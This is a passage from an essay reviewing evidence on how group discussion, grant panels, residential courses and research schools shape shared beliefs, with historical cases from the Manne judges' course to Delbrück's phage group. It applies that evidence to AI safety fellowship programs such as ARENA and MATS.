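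Mixed membership is probably the most important difference. The Colorado researchers put like-minded people together, which Deliberative Polls deliberately avoid. This explanation is also consistent with the experiments on evenly split groups, where opposing camps of undergraduates moved closer together. But it can't be the whole explanation, because random groups aren't always evenly divided. If 80 percent of the public supports a policy, a random group of 13 will usually contain about ten supporters. If membership were all that mattered, groups like this should have pushed the overall results toward polarization, and they didn't.

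The briefing papers might help by supplying arguments that nobody in the group would have thought of, but they seem to have little effect on their own. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier Deliberative Polls in which people who only received the information hardly changed their opinions. The papers may matter because they give a group's few dissenters arguments to use, and because the moderator has to make sure the group discusses those arguments.

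The evidence about moderators mainly concerns their neutrality. In Dallas, more than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. That rules out one way a moderator could make opinions more alike, but it doesn't show how the groups would have behaved without a moderator. Seeing informed people disagree on the expert panels should discourage deference, but every group in a poll attends the panels, so there is no comparison group for them either.

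Luskin and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Deliberative Polls discourage people from announcing their conclusions. A participant may argue that a policy would raise prices, but there are no votes or shows of hands, so nobody has a public position to defend. They add that researchers have little systematic evidence on what each feature does separately. The studies are therefore evidence for the features combined, and a program that borrowed only the briefing papers couldn't expect the same result.

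### Four panels of scientists

Voters might change their minds easily because they know little about most policies. Scientists who review grant applications know a good deal about what they are judging. Like AI safety researchers, they have to decide whether a piece of research is worth doing, and nobody can check their answers when the review ends.

In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues divided 42 experienced US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewers into four panels. Three panels met at a hotel and the other met by video. The panels reviewed real cancer research applications from a shared pool of 25, though not every panel received all of them. Before the meeting, three members of each panel read a given application closely and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then spent about 15 minutes discussing each application in the better-scoring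 half of its pile. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores and the rest of the panel scored the application privately.

Pier and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

**α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

Alpha is 1 if reviewers always give the same application the same score, and 0 if two scores for the same application differ as much as two scores drawn at random from all applications. It is negative if they differ even more. Researchers often treat 0.80 as reliable and anything below 0.67 as too weak even for tentative conclusions.

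Before the meetings, agreement across all the reviewers was close to chance (alpha = 0.084). The next table shows agreement within panels, averaged over the four panels, and agreement between panels.

| Scores | Within panels | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Three assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

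Opinions converged within each panel but not between panels. A scientist on any one panel might reasonably have thought that the group was getting closer to the application's real quality, but if the panels had been doing that, they should have converged on the same score.

Some of the agreement within panels comes from the rules. Under NIH procedure, the other panelists are expected to score within the range set by the three assigned reviewers, and anyone who goes outside it has to say so. If the three reviewers announce a 3, a 3 and a 4, the others have little room to disagree, so the figure of 0.665 is a poor measure of persuasion. But the rule doesn't bind the three reviewers, and their agreement still rose to 0.553. They announced their scores aloud, one after another, so that figure may include some public conformity.

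The apparent fall in agreement between panels comes largely from comparing different sets of applications. The 0.231 covers all the applications, but the later figures cover only those that panels discussed. Among the discussed applications alone, alpha between panels was already −0.012 before discussion, so it barely changed. A second test gives more support to the idea that discussion made the panels disagree more. On the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the range between the panels' average scores grew from 0.71 points to 1.31, but with so few applications this could still be chance (p = 0.051). The safer conclusion is that discussion failed to bring the panels closer to agreement.

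In one of the videos, reviewers changed their scores after a remark from the chair. Two panels discussed the same application, which the assigned reviewers in each panel had given an average of 3.0 beforehand. In the first panel, all three reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair then remarked that the discussion had raised serious concerns and that 4 was "a very high score", meaning a generous one. One reviewer immediately changed to 5, and the other two followed. That panel's final score, which NIH multiplies by ten, was 50, and the second panel's was 30.

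The chair's remark was about what a 4 ought to mean and added no new facts about the research, so the reviewers may have agreed about the application all along and changed only how they used the scale. Pier and colleagues found 15 cases of someone challenging another person's score like this, and the panels with more of them also changed their scores more often. With only four panels, that correlation is very weak evidence.

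If each trio of reviewers had settled on its own starting average, the distance between panels would have stayed the same. Since the distance grew, some reviewers must have had more influence than others, or something said in the discussion must have shifted the whole panel. Either could easily happen in a residency when a respected mentor gives an opinion.

### Do other grant panels behave the same way?

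An earlier experiment in Finland used a simpler design with more applications. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels, which reviewed the same 65 proposals in clinical medicine and epidemiology. Two reviewers on each panel scored each proposal on a six-point scale before the panel discussed it. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a 2018 review, puts the reliability of individual reviewers in this experiment at only about 0.23. That left plenty of room for improvement, but discussion didn't make the scores any more reliable.

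The same thing seems to happen in computer science, where conferences often have reviewers discuss submitted papers. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* summarizes earlier studies in which discussion increased agreement within each group of reviewers. Agreement between groups that discussed the same submission in parallel didn't improve and often fell.

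Reviews of European Union fellowship applications are a counterexample. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015) reports that experts, nearly always in groups of three, agreed closely before they met, so discussion had little disagreement to narrow. Their individual scores were also close to the ones they settled on afterwards. Discussion may also affect decisions less than scores. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (2020) notes that some studies estimate that discussion changes the funding outcome for only 10 to 13 percent of proposals.

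Recent work says more about why reviewers disagree than about how discussion affects them. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (2024) points out that several earlier studies examined only strong applications, and that reviewers agree more when weak ones are included. The lack of weak applications probably lowered initial agreement in the study by Pier and colleagues, since every application in their pool eventually won funding. Reviewers may be able to tell good research from bad without being able to rank the good research. Ranking is the harder task, and it is the one newcomers face when choosing between respectable alignment agendas.

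Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. They expected similar reviewers to agree more. Reviewers of the same sex did, but only slightly. Lasting differences between individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement, and the application itself for 24.1 percent. More than half remained unexplained. The study didn't examine discussion, but it suggests that a panel's final view may depend partly on chance. If reviewers' first impressions owe a lot to chance, so does the average of three reviewers' impressions, and a discussion that produces agreement can make that average look like a considered judgment.

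Agreement between reviewers is also weak evidence of accuracy when the applications are good. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes a reanalysis of NIH grants in which review scores predicted later success only for the top 2 percent. From there to the twentieth percentile, the scores were hardly better than a coin toss. Hesselberg and colleagues add that very high agreement can be a bad sign, because reviewers who are too alike may miss the same flaws.

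### How much of this carries over to a residency

Each of these settings has something in common with a residential research program, but none of them is a close match.

| Study | Conditions a residency shares | Conditions it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Like-minded members, unmoderated conversation | A required attempt at a verdict, a short discussion with no follow-up |
| Deliberative Polls | Small groups, assigned reading, visiting experts | Random membership, neutral moderators, a ban on voting |
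| America in One Room | Travel to one place, several days with the same people | Voters from two opposing parties, a control group |
| Pier and colleagues | Trained people judging research without an answer key | An announced score range, about 15 minutes per judgment |
| Fogelholm and colleagues | Separate groups judging similar proposals | Random assignment to groups, identical proposals for each group |

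A single program may resemble different studies depending on what its members are discussing. Nearly everyone at ARENA or MATS starts on the same side about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, as members of the Colorado groups did on their topics, so discussion is likely to strengthen their concern. Fellows from different streams who argue over dinner about interpretability and AI control have more mixed views. They lack the moderators and balanced reading of a Deliberative Poll, but they are more likely than the Colorado groups to hear the other side. A mentor and two fellows deciding whether a project is promising are most like a grant panel. They will probably agree with each other, but another stream might have reached a different conclusion.

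Residencies also give people reasons to agree, which most participants in these studies lacked. A fellow hoping for an extension has more to lose by disagreeing with a mentor than those participants did. The voters in Dallas went home on Sunday and didn't depend on their moderator for a job recommendation. Grant reviewers already had careers, and those on the constructed panels knew that their scores wouldn't affect anyone's funding.

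On the other hand, fellows can run experiments. The voters and reviewers could only talk and read, so they could not test a popular opinion during the meeting. A fellow who doubts the method most housemates favor can try it on a model that week and show them the result. This helps only with questions that an experiment on today's models can answer in a few weeks.

The largest difference is duration. The discussions in these studies lasted between fifteen minutes and a long weekend, whereas a MATS fellow may spend a year in the program. The early experiments stopped following their subjects after another round of ratings, and the Dallas participants answered their questionnaire just before they left. Neither can show whether twelve weeks of conversation over dinner would enlarge a small shift, or whether people would get bored of the subject and return to their earlier opinions.

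## What have studies of residential courses and summer schools found?

A short residential course can change people's decisions for years afterward. The strongest evidence comes from the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, an economics course that trained almost half of all American federal judges between 1976 and 1999. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) studied the course using the public record of judges' decisions before and after they attended.

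### Economics at a beachside hotel

Henry Manne was an early promoter of law and economics, a movement that assesses legal rules by their costs and benefits. His course for judges lasted two to three weeks. The organizers paid for a beachside hotel and let the judges bring their families. Classes ran six days a week, sometimes until ten at night, and Judge Thomas Curran's wife told him that she saw no more of him there than at home.

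Pro-business foundations and large corporations provided much of the money. The lecturers included economists with different politics, but their topics were less balanced. Milton Friedman usually began with the case for legalizing drugs. Paul Samuelson, on the liberal side, talked mostly about personal investing, and Orley Ashenfelter explained how to predict the price of wine from the weather. George Priest, who often taught on the course, later wrote that a liberal economist teaching supply and demand "is hardly dangerous".

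A judge who likes economics is more likely to sign up for an economics course, so comparing judges who went with judges who didn't would mix up selection and influence. Ash and colleagues therefore left out the judges who never went. They measured how each attendee's decisions changed after the course, and compared that with the changes over the same years among judges who attended at a different time. In words, their model is:

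**outcome = judge's own level + court's level that year + γ × attended + controls + error**

*Attended* is 0 before a judge takes the course and 1 afterward. The judge's own level accounts for anything about the judge that never changes, such as upbringing. The court's level accounts for anything that affected all its judges in a given year. The remaining difference, γ, is the estimated effect of the course. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges on the same court decided similar cases.

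This works only if judges didn't choose when to attend because their views were already changing. The admission rule helps because the organizers took judges in order of application. From 1977 until the late 1980s they had more applicants than places, so late applicants had to wait for another session. The party of the president who appointed a judge didn't predict the year of attendance, although older judges tended to go earlier. Other oversubscribed programs could use their waiting lists to make a similar comparison.

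### What the judges did differently

The course changed how judges wrote and how they ruled. In the table, "short run" means up to about six years after the course.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal opinions, short run | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.13 |
| Economics language in appeal opinions, all years | +0.03 standard deviations | 0.10 |
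| Votes against labor and environmental regulators, short run | +16 points | 7 |
| Votes against labor and environmental regulators, all years | +17 points | 5 |
| Prison sentence given, all crimes, short run | +6 points | 3 |
| Prison sentence given, crimes other than drugs, short run | +8 points | 3 |
| Prison sentence given, drug crimes, short run | +5 points | 5 |

Ash and colleagues measured judges' language with software that compares the wording of an opinion with a list of terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". They estimated the overall short-run effect at about 0.3 standard deviations. Judges did not write more like academics in general, and they used no more statistical language than before, perhaps less. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who attended two of Manne's seminars, thanked him for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses", but most judges seem to have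 picked up the economic concepts without the statistical techniques.

The effect on prison sentences is the most surprising, because the course covered little criminal law. Economists had argued that severe punishment could make up for a low chance of catching the offender. But they had also pointed out that prison is expensive, so the course could have made judges more lenient. Apparently the judges applied a general way of thinking from the course to criminal sentencing.

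Ash and colleagues connect the smaller effect for drug crimes with Friedman's argument that such crimes have no victims. The estimates are too imprecise to show that judges absorbed particular opinions such as this one, as well as a method. The two estimates differ by about 3 points, and if they are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 6.

Some of the change may have been learning. Ash and colleagues cite earlier research that found trained judges' antitrust decisions were less likely to be appealed. But later judges did not cite trained judges' opinions more often than before. Henry Butler, a former director of the course, used to tell judges that economics shouldn't change the result in many of their cases if they were doing their job right. The 16-point shift on regulators suggests either that the course had more effect than he expected or that many judges had not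 been doing their job right.

Judges could also learn from their teachers without agreeing with them. Robert Carter, a district judge who called himself a social progressive, thought that the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he said that they had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against its benefit. Someone who read only his judicial opinions might have thought that he had come to share the economists' views.

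### Did the effect last?

The change in votes against regulators is as large over all later years as in the first six, but the difference in language nearly disappears. Judges who attended may have gone back to writing as they used to, or other judges may have started using the same language. The comparison group consists of judges who also took the course, often later, and presumably picked up the language when they did. Judges who never attended seem to have learned it elsewhere, since the effect on language is no longer statistically significant once Ash and colleagues include them. In the data from before 1987, when economics was still new to most courts, the effect is close to half a standard deviation in both the short run and the long run.

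If the effect fades because untrained judges catch up with trained ones, the fading is a sign of homogenization, since the gap closes because all the judges now write in the same way. The method can't show whether this happened, because future attendees are a useful comparison group only until they attend.

Any lasting effects may not have come entirely from the two weeks at the hotel, because a course that introduces people to one another can continue to influence them after it ends. The organizers kept sending judges material and inviting them to further events, and some judges went on to advanced courses. Among judges appointed by Republicans, attendees were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers.

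The size of the effects is also open to doubt, because in the main version of the analysis, judges had already begun to vote against regulators more often in the three years before the course. This earlier trend disappears in several other versions, such as one that allows each judge a separate time trend. Ash and colleagues still accept that some judges may have been moving in this direction anyway, with the course only reinforcing the shift.

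The results also depend on how cases are weighted. The main estimates give each year of a judge's work the same weight, however many cases the judge decided that year. If every case counts equally instead, the effects on language and on votes against regulators don't hold up, but the effect on prison sentences does. The language result changes partly because courts had more cases in later years, when the course made less difference.

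Ash and colleagues also suggest that the course could explain a tenth of the rise in conservative voting on the appeals courts from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. That figure is much less reliable than the others because it is based on an estimate that attending made a judge 5 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote in an economics case, with a standard error of 7 points.

### Four years at Bennington

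A study at Bennington College in Vermont provides older evidence about persistence. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb began teaching there in 1934, when it was a new college for women. Many students arrived in the middle of the Depression from wealthy, very conservative families. Newcomb measured their political attitudes repeatedly during college. According to Converse (1994), in *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, they became steadily more liberal, and the students who were most involved in college life and most respected by their peers changed the most.

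Newcomb went back to the same women around 1960, when they were middle-aged. Their views had changed very little, and those who had become liberal at college were no more likely to have stopped being liberal than those who had arrived liberal. He was interviewing them again when he died in 1984.

If conservative new students had talked only to one another, the experiments on group polarization suggest they would have become more conservative, as the groups from Colorado Springs did. They became less conservative instead, so something else must have influenced them, perhaps older students, teachers, or events outside the college.

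The Depression was making radical reform popular across the country, so some of these students might have moved left anywhere. Newcomb compared them with students at two other colleges, Skidmore and Williams, and his later follow-up compared the graduates with similar women, including their sisters. But the women weren't randomly assigned to Bennington, so these comparisons can't fully separate the effect of the college from selection. Newcomb also took part in the political life he was studying. He had joined the Socialist Party a few years earlier, and he helped to organize student political groups at Bennington.

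The most involved students changed more than the others, which is some evidence that the college influenced them. But students could also have become popular because they had taken up the views that the college admired. Hyman (1960) describes how Newcomb came to explain the differences between students by their *reference groups*, the groups people use to judge themselves or to decide what to think. A student who still cared most about her family's opinion might not change at all, even if she and her roommate heard the same conversations every evening.

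*The Differential Effects of Housing on College Freshmen* (Chesin, 1967) found that the mere presence of older students in a residence did not significantly affect the attitudes, values or behavior of first-year students at Michigan State University. Older students at Bennington may have had more influence because newcomers wanted their approval.

Newcomb later studied students in shared living units for two years, starting before they had met, to see whether people befriended those who already agreed with them or came to agree with their friends over time. His theory allowed for both. It held that if two friends disagree about something important to them, one of them may change their mind, or they may come to like each other less.

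The students' age may have made the change last. Krosnick and Alwin, in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, used American election surveys from 1956 to 1980 to test how readily people change their political attitudes at different ages. Openness to change was highest in late adolescence and early adulthood, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Bennington's students were in that most open age group, but Manne's course seems to have changed the rulings of judges who were past it, some of them over 60. Perhaps it is easier to give an older professional a new way to decide cases than a new political identity.

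### Mixed teams and bunched topics in Santa Fe

Manne's judges followed a fixed syllabus, so they naturally moved toward what it taught. Participants in the Santa Fe Institute's Complex Systems Summer School have much more freedom. They live together for four weeks and attend lectures, but they choose their own research projects and partners. In 2019, for example, they wrote ideas on a whiteboard and signed up for the ones they liked.

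Brown, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *A breeding pool of ideas*, collected the school's records from 2005 to 2019, except for 2011, when too little information survived. These cover 823 participants and 322 projects. To see whether people worked with their own kind, they took the share of each participant's collaborators who came from each discipline, squared the shares and added them up:

**H = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …**

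H is 1 if all of someone's collaborators come from one discipline, and falls as they are spread more evenly across disciplines. Brown and colleagues then shuffled the participants among the positions in the network 500 times to find the values of H that would arise by chance. They did the same for gender, career stage, country and the prestige of people's universities.

Except for discipline, the teams looked much as they would if people had been assigned at random. Participants worked with people from their own discipline somewhat more than expected by chance in seven of the fourteen years, and clearly more in three of those. Mathematicians and statisticians worked together about one and a half times as often as expected. Even so, most teams included at least two disciplines. Brown and colleagues suggest that the school's lack of hierarchy helped, as did the freedom to pursue projects that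 didn't lead to a publication or serve anyone's career.

Topics were much less evenly spread than people. The table compares the six largest disciplines.

| Discipline | Share of participants | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 18% | 19% |
| Social and behavioral sciences | 17% | 35% |
| Physical sciences | 17% | 3% |
| Computing | 10% | 14% |
| Engineering | 10% | 2% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 7% | 3% |

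The overall loss of variety was modest, although the obvious reading is that living together drew people toward the same subject. The formula for H also gives the chance that two people or projects picked at random share a discipline. Excluding those whose discipline is unknown, this chance is about 14 percent for participants and 19 percent for project topics, which is equivalent to going from about seven equally common disciplines to about five. Physics nearly vanished as a topic, but plenty of others remained.

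Mixing the teams may have caused some of the bunching. A biologist, an economist and an engineer who want to work together for a month need a subject they can all follow. Everyone knows something about how people behave, but few of them could contribute much to a project on condensed matter. Brown and colleagues similarly suggest that the technical concepts in physics, engineering and mathematics may have put outsiders off. An organizer who mixes disciplines hoping for unusual research could end up with many projects on the most accessible topic.

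It's also possible that the physicists changed their topic without changing their methods. Physicists often apply their techniques to crowds, the spread of disease and the formation of beliefs, and such a project might count as social science here. In that case the teams would still have been working in quite different ways. To find out, someone would have to classify the projects' methods separately from their topics.

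The data also don't include what participants wanted to study when they arrived. A physicist who pays to attend a school on complex systems may already have wanted to work outside physics. Brown and colleagues assigned each project a single discipline by hand, even though 23 percent of projects spanned several. They worked from web pages that participants edited during the school, so the data may reflect early plans rather than finished projects. These problems don't make it likely that the imbalance between social and physical science is an illusion, but they limit what we can conclude about beliefs.

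### Influence from the next table

A three-week startup bootcamp in New Delhi provides better evidence of influence between participants. Stanford GSB's *Why You Should Have an Extrovert on Your Startup Team* says that more than 100 entrepreneurs attended the program in June 2014. The organizers randomly assigned participants to teams, and in the first week each team designed a software product for the Indian wedding industry. The bootcamp ran from nine to five, so it tests the effect of working in the same place more than the effect of living there.

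Hasan and Koning (2019), in *Prior ties and the limits of peer effects on startup team performance*, found that teams at a bootcamp built better prototypes when nearby teams were doing well. When the nearby teams' performance was one standard deviation higher, a team's own prototype was about two-thirds of a standard deviation better. This was true only of teams whose members had few earlier connections at the bootcamp. Teams with many connections spent less time with their neighbors, whose performance made no difference to their prototypes.

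The effect makes neighbors more similar in quality. It is weaker evidence that they built the same thing, because two prototypes can be equally good and have nothing in common. The effect also depends on whom people happen to sit beside, so the gap between strong and weak neighborhoods could widen while the teams within each became more alike.

Organizers often struggle to create this kind of influence on purpose. Hasan and Koning mention earlier attempts that failed because people assigned to groups sought out others of similar ability, ethnicity or class. This suggests that in an AI safety program, participants who met in an earlier program may influence newcomers less than you would expect from the seating plan, and may be less open to influence themselves.

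*Conversations and idea generation* (Hasan and Koning, 2019) describes a second experiment at the bootcamp, which examined the quality of people's ideas after they talked with randomly assigned partners. People who scored high on openness to experience had much better ideas after talking to extroverts and worse ones after talking to introverts. People who scored low on openness had mediocre ideas whoever they talked to. So random conversations probably made the open participants' ideas more unequal in quality, the opposite of what one would expect if talking averaged people out.

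Koning (2016), in *Field experiments in networks, innovation and entrepreneurship*, used participants' work journals and the text of their ideas to show that random partners also affected the words people wrote. At a separate three-day bootcamp for 167 startup founders, he found that pairing a founder at random with a better manager led the founder to write plans that delegated more. When founders could choose whose advice to take, they preferred better managers.

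Earlier training can limit this influence too. *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?* (Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the founders of 100 Indian technology firms received management advice from other founders. Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the research, which has the same title, reports that founders with business degrees or startup accelerator experience did not respond to the advice. They may have already known most of it, or had more confidence in what they had learned elsewhere.

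### Copying tools and catching enthusiasm

The closest evidence on choice of method, as opposed to performance or word choice, comes from a large American office building for startups, where management randomly assigned office space to 251 companies. Roche (2022) found that a company was more likely to adopt a web technology if a nearby company already used it. The effect was strongest at short distances, and beyond 20 meters, companies on the same floor had no more influence than companies on different floors. Social contact seemed to be the main cause.

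Here companies did come to make the same choices as their neighbors. But influence that stops after 20 meters creates clusters, so the building as a whole can still contain a wide range of technologies. It might also be sensible to copy a tool from a neighbor who can help when it breaks.

An attitude can spread in a similar way. Becker, Ebbers and Engel (2023) surveyed participants in a five-month startup accelerator four times about their friendships and their passion for founding companies and for inventing things. They used a statistical model in which friendships and attitudes develop together to estimate how much of the similarity between friends came from choosing similar friends and how much from later influence. For passion for founding, choosing similar friends explained 34 percent of the similarity between friends and influence explained 57 percent. Influence was stronger within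 startup teams than between other peers.

They found neither effect for passion for inventing. So people influenced one another's enthusiasm for becoming founders, but not, as far as the study could detect, how much they liked the creative part of the work. ARENA's question about whether AI safety is the right field for a participant is probably closer to passion for founding, so the answers could rise without any change in which research the participant finds interesting. The 57 percent figure is less certain than the New Delhi results because the friendships were not assigned at random and the split between selection and influence depends on the model.

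### Spread, direction and persistence

The four main studies each measured different things, and none followed the spread of beliefs from beginning to end.

| Setting | Spread | Direction | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manne course | Not tested | Against regulators, toward prison sentences | Votes changed for years, while the difference in language faded |
| Bennington | Unclear, since some students moved much more than others | More liberal | Still present around 1960 |
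| Santa Fe | Topics somewhat less varied than participants' disciplines | Toward social and behavioral science | Not tested |
| New Delhi | Neighboring teams closer in quality if they had few earlier ties | Up or down with the neighbors | Not tested |

A large shift in the average wouldn't necessarily have made the judges as a whole more alike. Suppose that trained and untrained judges start with the same average and the same spread, a share *p* of them take the course, and everyone who takes it moves by *d* standard deviations. Disagreement within each group stays the same, but the new gap between them raises the total variance by this fraction of its original value:

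**p(1 − p)d²**

With 40 percent of judges trained and a shift of half a standard deviation, about the size of the effect on votes against regulators, the variance among judges rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25, or 6 percent. The increase is largest when half the judges have attended, and it disappears when all of them have. A course that shifted every attendee equally would therefore make the judiciary slightly more varied for a while, but never less varied than at the start.

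To narrow the range of views, the course would have to move the judges who began furthest from its teachers more than those who began close. Judge Carter's experience makes that plausible, as does the result from Dallas, where Republicans moved much further on refugees than Democrats did. But Ash and colleagues estimated average effects, which don't show whether this happened. They could check by grouping judges by their voting records before the course and comparing how much each group changed afterward.

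Such a narrowing seems more likely the more teachers and participants agree on who deserves respect. At Bennington, the most admired students had shifted their views furthest, so a newcomer who wanted to be like them had a clear direction to follow. In New Delhi and the startup offices, influence depended on who was sitting nearby, so it pulled different people in different directions. A scientific apprenticeship combines both kinds of influence, since a student may spend years with one admired teacher and the same few colleagues.

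## What do scientific schools show about shared beliefs and discovery?

Historians call such a group a research school. The usual definition comes from Gerald Geison, who in 1981 described small groups of established researchers and their advanced students working together on "a reasonably coherent programme of research", in one institution and in constant contact. Some of these groups made great discoveries while their members shared a teacher, a technique and many opinions.

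Nineteenth-century scientists often used "school" as an insult. Servos (1993), in *Research Schools and Their Histories*, quotes the chemist Henry Armstrong complaining that Wilhelm Ostwald's followers treated unbelievers as heretics and controlled most of the journals. August Kekulé, who studied with four leading chemists, advised students to free themselves from "the spirit of the school". Historians grew much friendlier to schools after about 1970. Servos points out that eminent scientists have often trained in the laboratories of other eminent scientists, so schooling evidently doesn't dull everyone's imagination. But famous laboratories get their pick of applicants, and historians tend to write about the schools that became famous.

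### Two chemistry laboratories

This line of research began with *The Chemist Breeders* (Morrell, 1972), which compared Justus Liebig's successful laboratory at Giessen, in Germany, with Thomas Thomson's relatively unsuccessful one in Glasgow. Both men began training chemists in the laboratory around the 1820s. Liebig's pupils later ran laboratories modeled on his, while Thomson eventually sent his best pupils to Liebig.

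Morrell thought a school did best with a director whom people wanted to follow and whose program of work was too big for one person. It also needed a regular supply of keen students, simple and fast techniques, easy access to publication, and money from the institution. Geison's list also included the group's social cohesion.

Technique made the clearest difference. Chemists determined how much carbon an organic compound contained by burning it and measuring the carbon dioxide, but before about 1830 only a few of the best in Europe could do this accurately. Liebig absorbed the gas in glass bulbs of potash solution and calculated the carbon from the weight the bulbs gained. Ordinary students could learn this method, and Morrell calls the result a "knowledge factory". After preliminary training, Liebig made his students work on their own under his general supervision, and only about a fifth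 of them pursued organic chemistry problems that he had suggested and directed.

Thomson had his students collect evidence for a conclusion he already favored, the chemist William Prout's proposal that the atomic weight of every element was a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. The students analyzed more than a quarter of the salts he needed. In 1825 he published the results, with great confidence in their accuracy. Two years later Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading analytical chemist in Europe, wrote that Thomson had carried out many of the key experiments at his writing desk. Thomson denied inventing anything, but later measurements confirmed that his figures were unreliable. Chlorine atoms, for example, are on average about 35.2 times as heavy as hydrogen atoms, which is not a whole-number multiple. Chemists in Britain and America went on using Thomson's weights for about ten years, while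 those on the Continent sided with Berzelius.

According to Morrell, Liebig succeeded where Thomson failed partly because he had a better technique and had chosen a field that was just opening up. Thomson, in his later work on minerals, was competing with many talented analysts. The two cases therefore don't show that Liebig succeeded because he shared a method or that Thomson failed because he shared a conclusion.

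A residential program reproduces some of the conditions for a successful school much better than others.

| Condition | In a residential AI safety program |
|---|---|
| A director with a large program of work | Present in a MATS stream, mostly absent from a taught course such as ARENA |
| A steady supply of keen students | Present, since ARENA has many more applicants than places |
| Simple, fast and reliable techniques | Partly present, though ARENA's staff expect techniques to date quickly |
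| Easy access to publication | Present, since fellows can post their work online |
| Money from an institution | Present |
| Years of constant contact with the director | Mostly absent, since many fellows stay for months and may see their mentor for an hour a week |

Easy publication can shield a school from outside criticism. Morrell thought it best for the director to own the journal, but the sociologist Diana Crane, whom Servos discusses, considered a school's having its own journal a sign that it was unhealthy, for this reason. Thomson had founded a journal himself, and the criticism that mattered came from Sweden.

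### Seven viruses and a summer course

Max Delbrück's phage course is the closest historical match for a program like ARENA. It was short, it taught the same techniques to people from several disciplines, and its founders meant it to bring newcomers into a small field.

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. Delbrück was a physicist who wanted to know how genes copy themselves, and phages appealed to him because he could count them with very simple equipment. An experimenter spreads a diluted sample over a dish covered with bacteria, and by the next morning each virus has produced a visible hole in the bacterial layer. If a tenth of a milliliter of a sample diluted a millionfold leaves 150 holes, the original contained 1.5 billion viruses per milliliter. In *How It Was*, Delbrück recalled that such easy experiments on "something like atoms in biology" were beyond his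 wildest dreams.

But laboratories couldn't combine their counts, because until 1944 most used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. When two results differed, nobody knew whether the cause was the virus, the bacterium or the experimenter. Hayes (1993), in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs*, describes how Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty" in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven viruses, T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. A single virus produced about 200 new ones in half an hour, and after the treaty a laboratory that got a very different number from the same virus could look for the reason in its own procedure.

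The course began in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island where Delbrück and his friends already spent their summers, and it ran every year for 26 years. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test in multiplying and dividing large numbers. Delbrück said in a 1978 Caltech interview that he had tried teaching the material to undergraduates in Nashville who couldn't divide 5 × 10⁷ by 3 × 10⁴, and that it would have taken another three weeks to teach them.

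Others could soon teach the techniques without Delbrück, who was the main instructor for only the first three years. Mark Adams took the course in its second year and then taught it nearly every summer. His written guide to the methods became an appendix to his book on phages, so people could learn them without going to Long Island.

More than 400 people took the phage course. At least 30 of the roughly 130 who attended in its first ten years became recognized phage researchers or bacterial geneticists, but nobody knows how many would have done so anyway. Delbrück said that only a few participants became phage workers, but he thought the course had also produced "quite a number of people who could read the phage literature with understanding". These readers may have been as valuable as the phage workers, since they could find mistakes in the group's work and their careers didn't depend on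 the group.

Participants learned attitudes as well as techniques. James Watson, who later co-discovered the structure of DNA, spent the summer of 1948 at Cold Spring Harbor with Delbrück and his circle, the phage group. According to Hayes, Watson wrote that his approach to science and to people became "indelibly fixed" there. The group also joked about its own devotion, calling Cold Spring Harbor and Caltech its "Mecca and Medina" in a book of essays for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday, Caltech's magazine reported.

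### What the seven viruses couldn't show

The treaty also made it easy to ignore lysogeny, an important kind of infection in which a phage lies dormant inside a bacterium. The bacterium passes the phage on to its descendants until one of them eventually bursts and releases new viruses. The T viruses generally kill the bacteria they infect, so researchers could learn nothing about lysogeny from them, as Bertani (2004) explains in *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century*. He thinks that restricting materials and techniques helps laboratories work together, but that too much restriction delays discoveries.

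Delbrück knew about lysogeny but doubted that it was real. The French microbiologist André Lwoff wrote that "the founder of the phage church did not believe in the existence of lysogeny", as Brüssow (2025) relates in *MicroNobelHero*. His doubt had some basis at the time, because stray viruses could have contaminated a culture of apparently healthy bacteria that kept producing viruses. Delbrück was also hard to convince about most things, and Hayes reports that his usual response to a new result was "I don't believe a word of it". He later wrongly rejected Seymour Benzer's findings about the body clock, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Happy birthday Max Delbruck* (2016). A leader this skeptical can protect a group from bad results, but may also teach students to dismiss good ones.

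Lwoff was well placed to correct him. He met the phage group at a Cold Spring Harbor meeting in 1946 and found it exciting, but he never took the course, and he worked at the Pasteur Institute in Paris with a different bacterium. Around 1949 he began watching single bacteria in tiny drops and showed that a lone lysogenic cell could burst and release infectious viruses. In 1950 he and his colleagues exposed a culture to ultraviolet light, and the bacteria burst en masse, releasing hundreds of viruses per cell, according to *Lysogenic Induction*. Other researchers could now produce the effect at will. By 1951 Delbrück and Jean Weigle were publishing on lysogeny themselves, using a virus called lambda.

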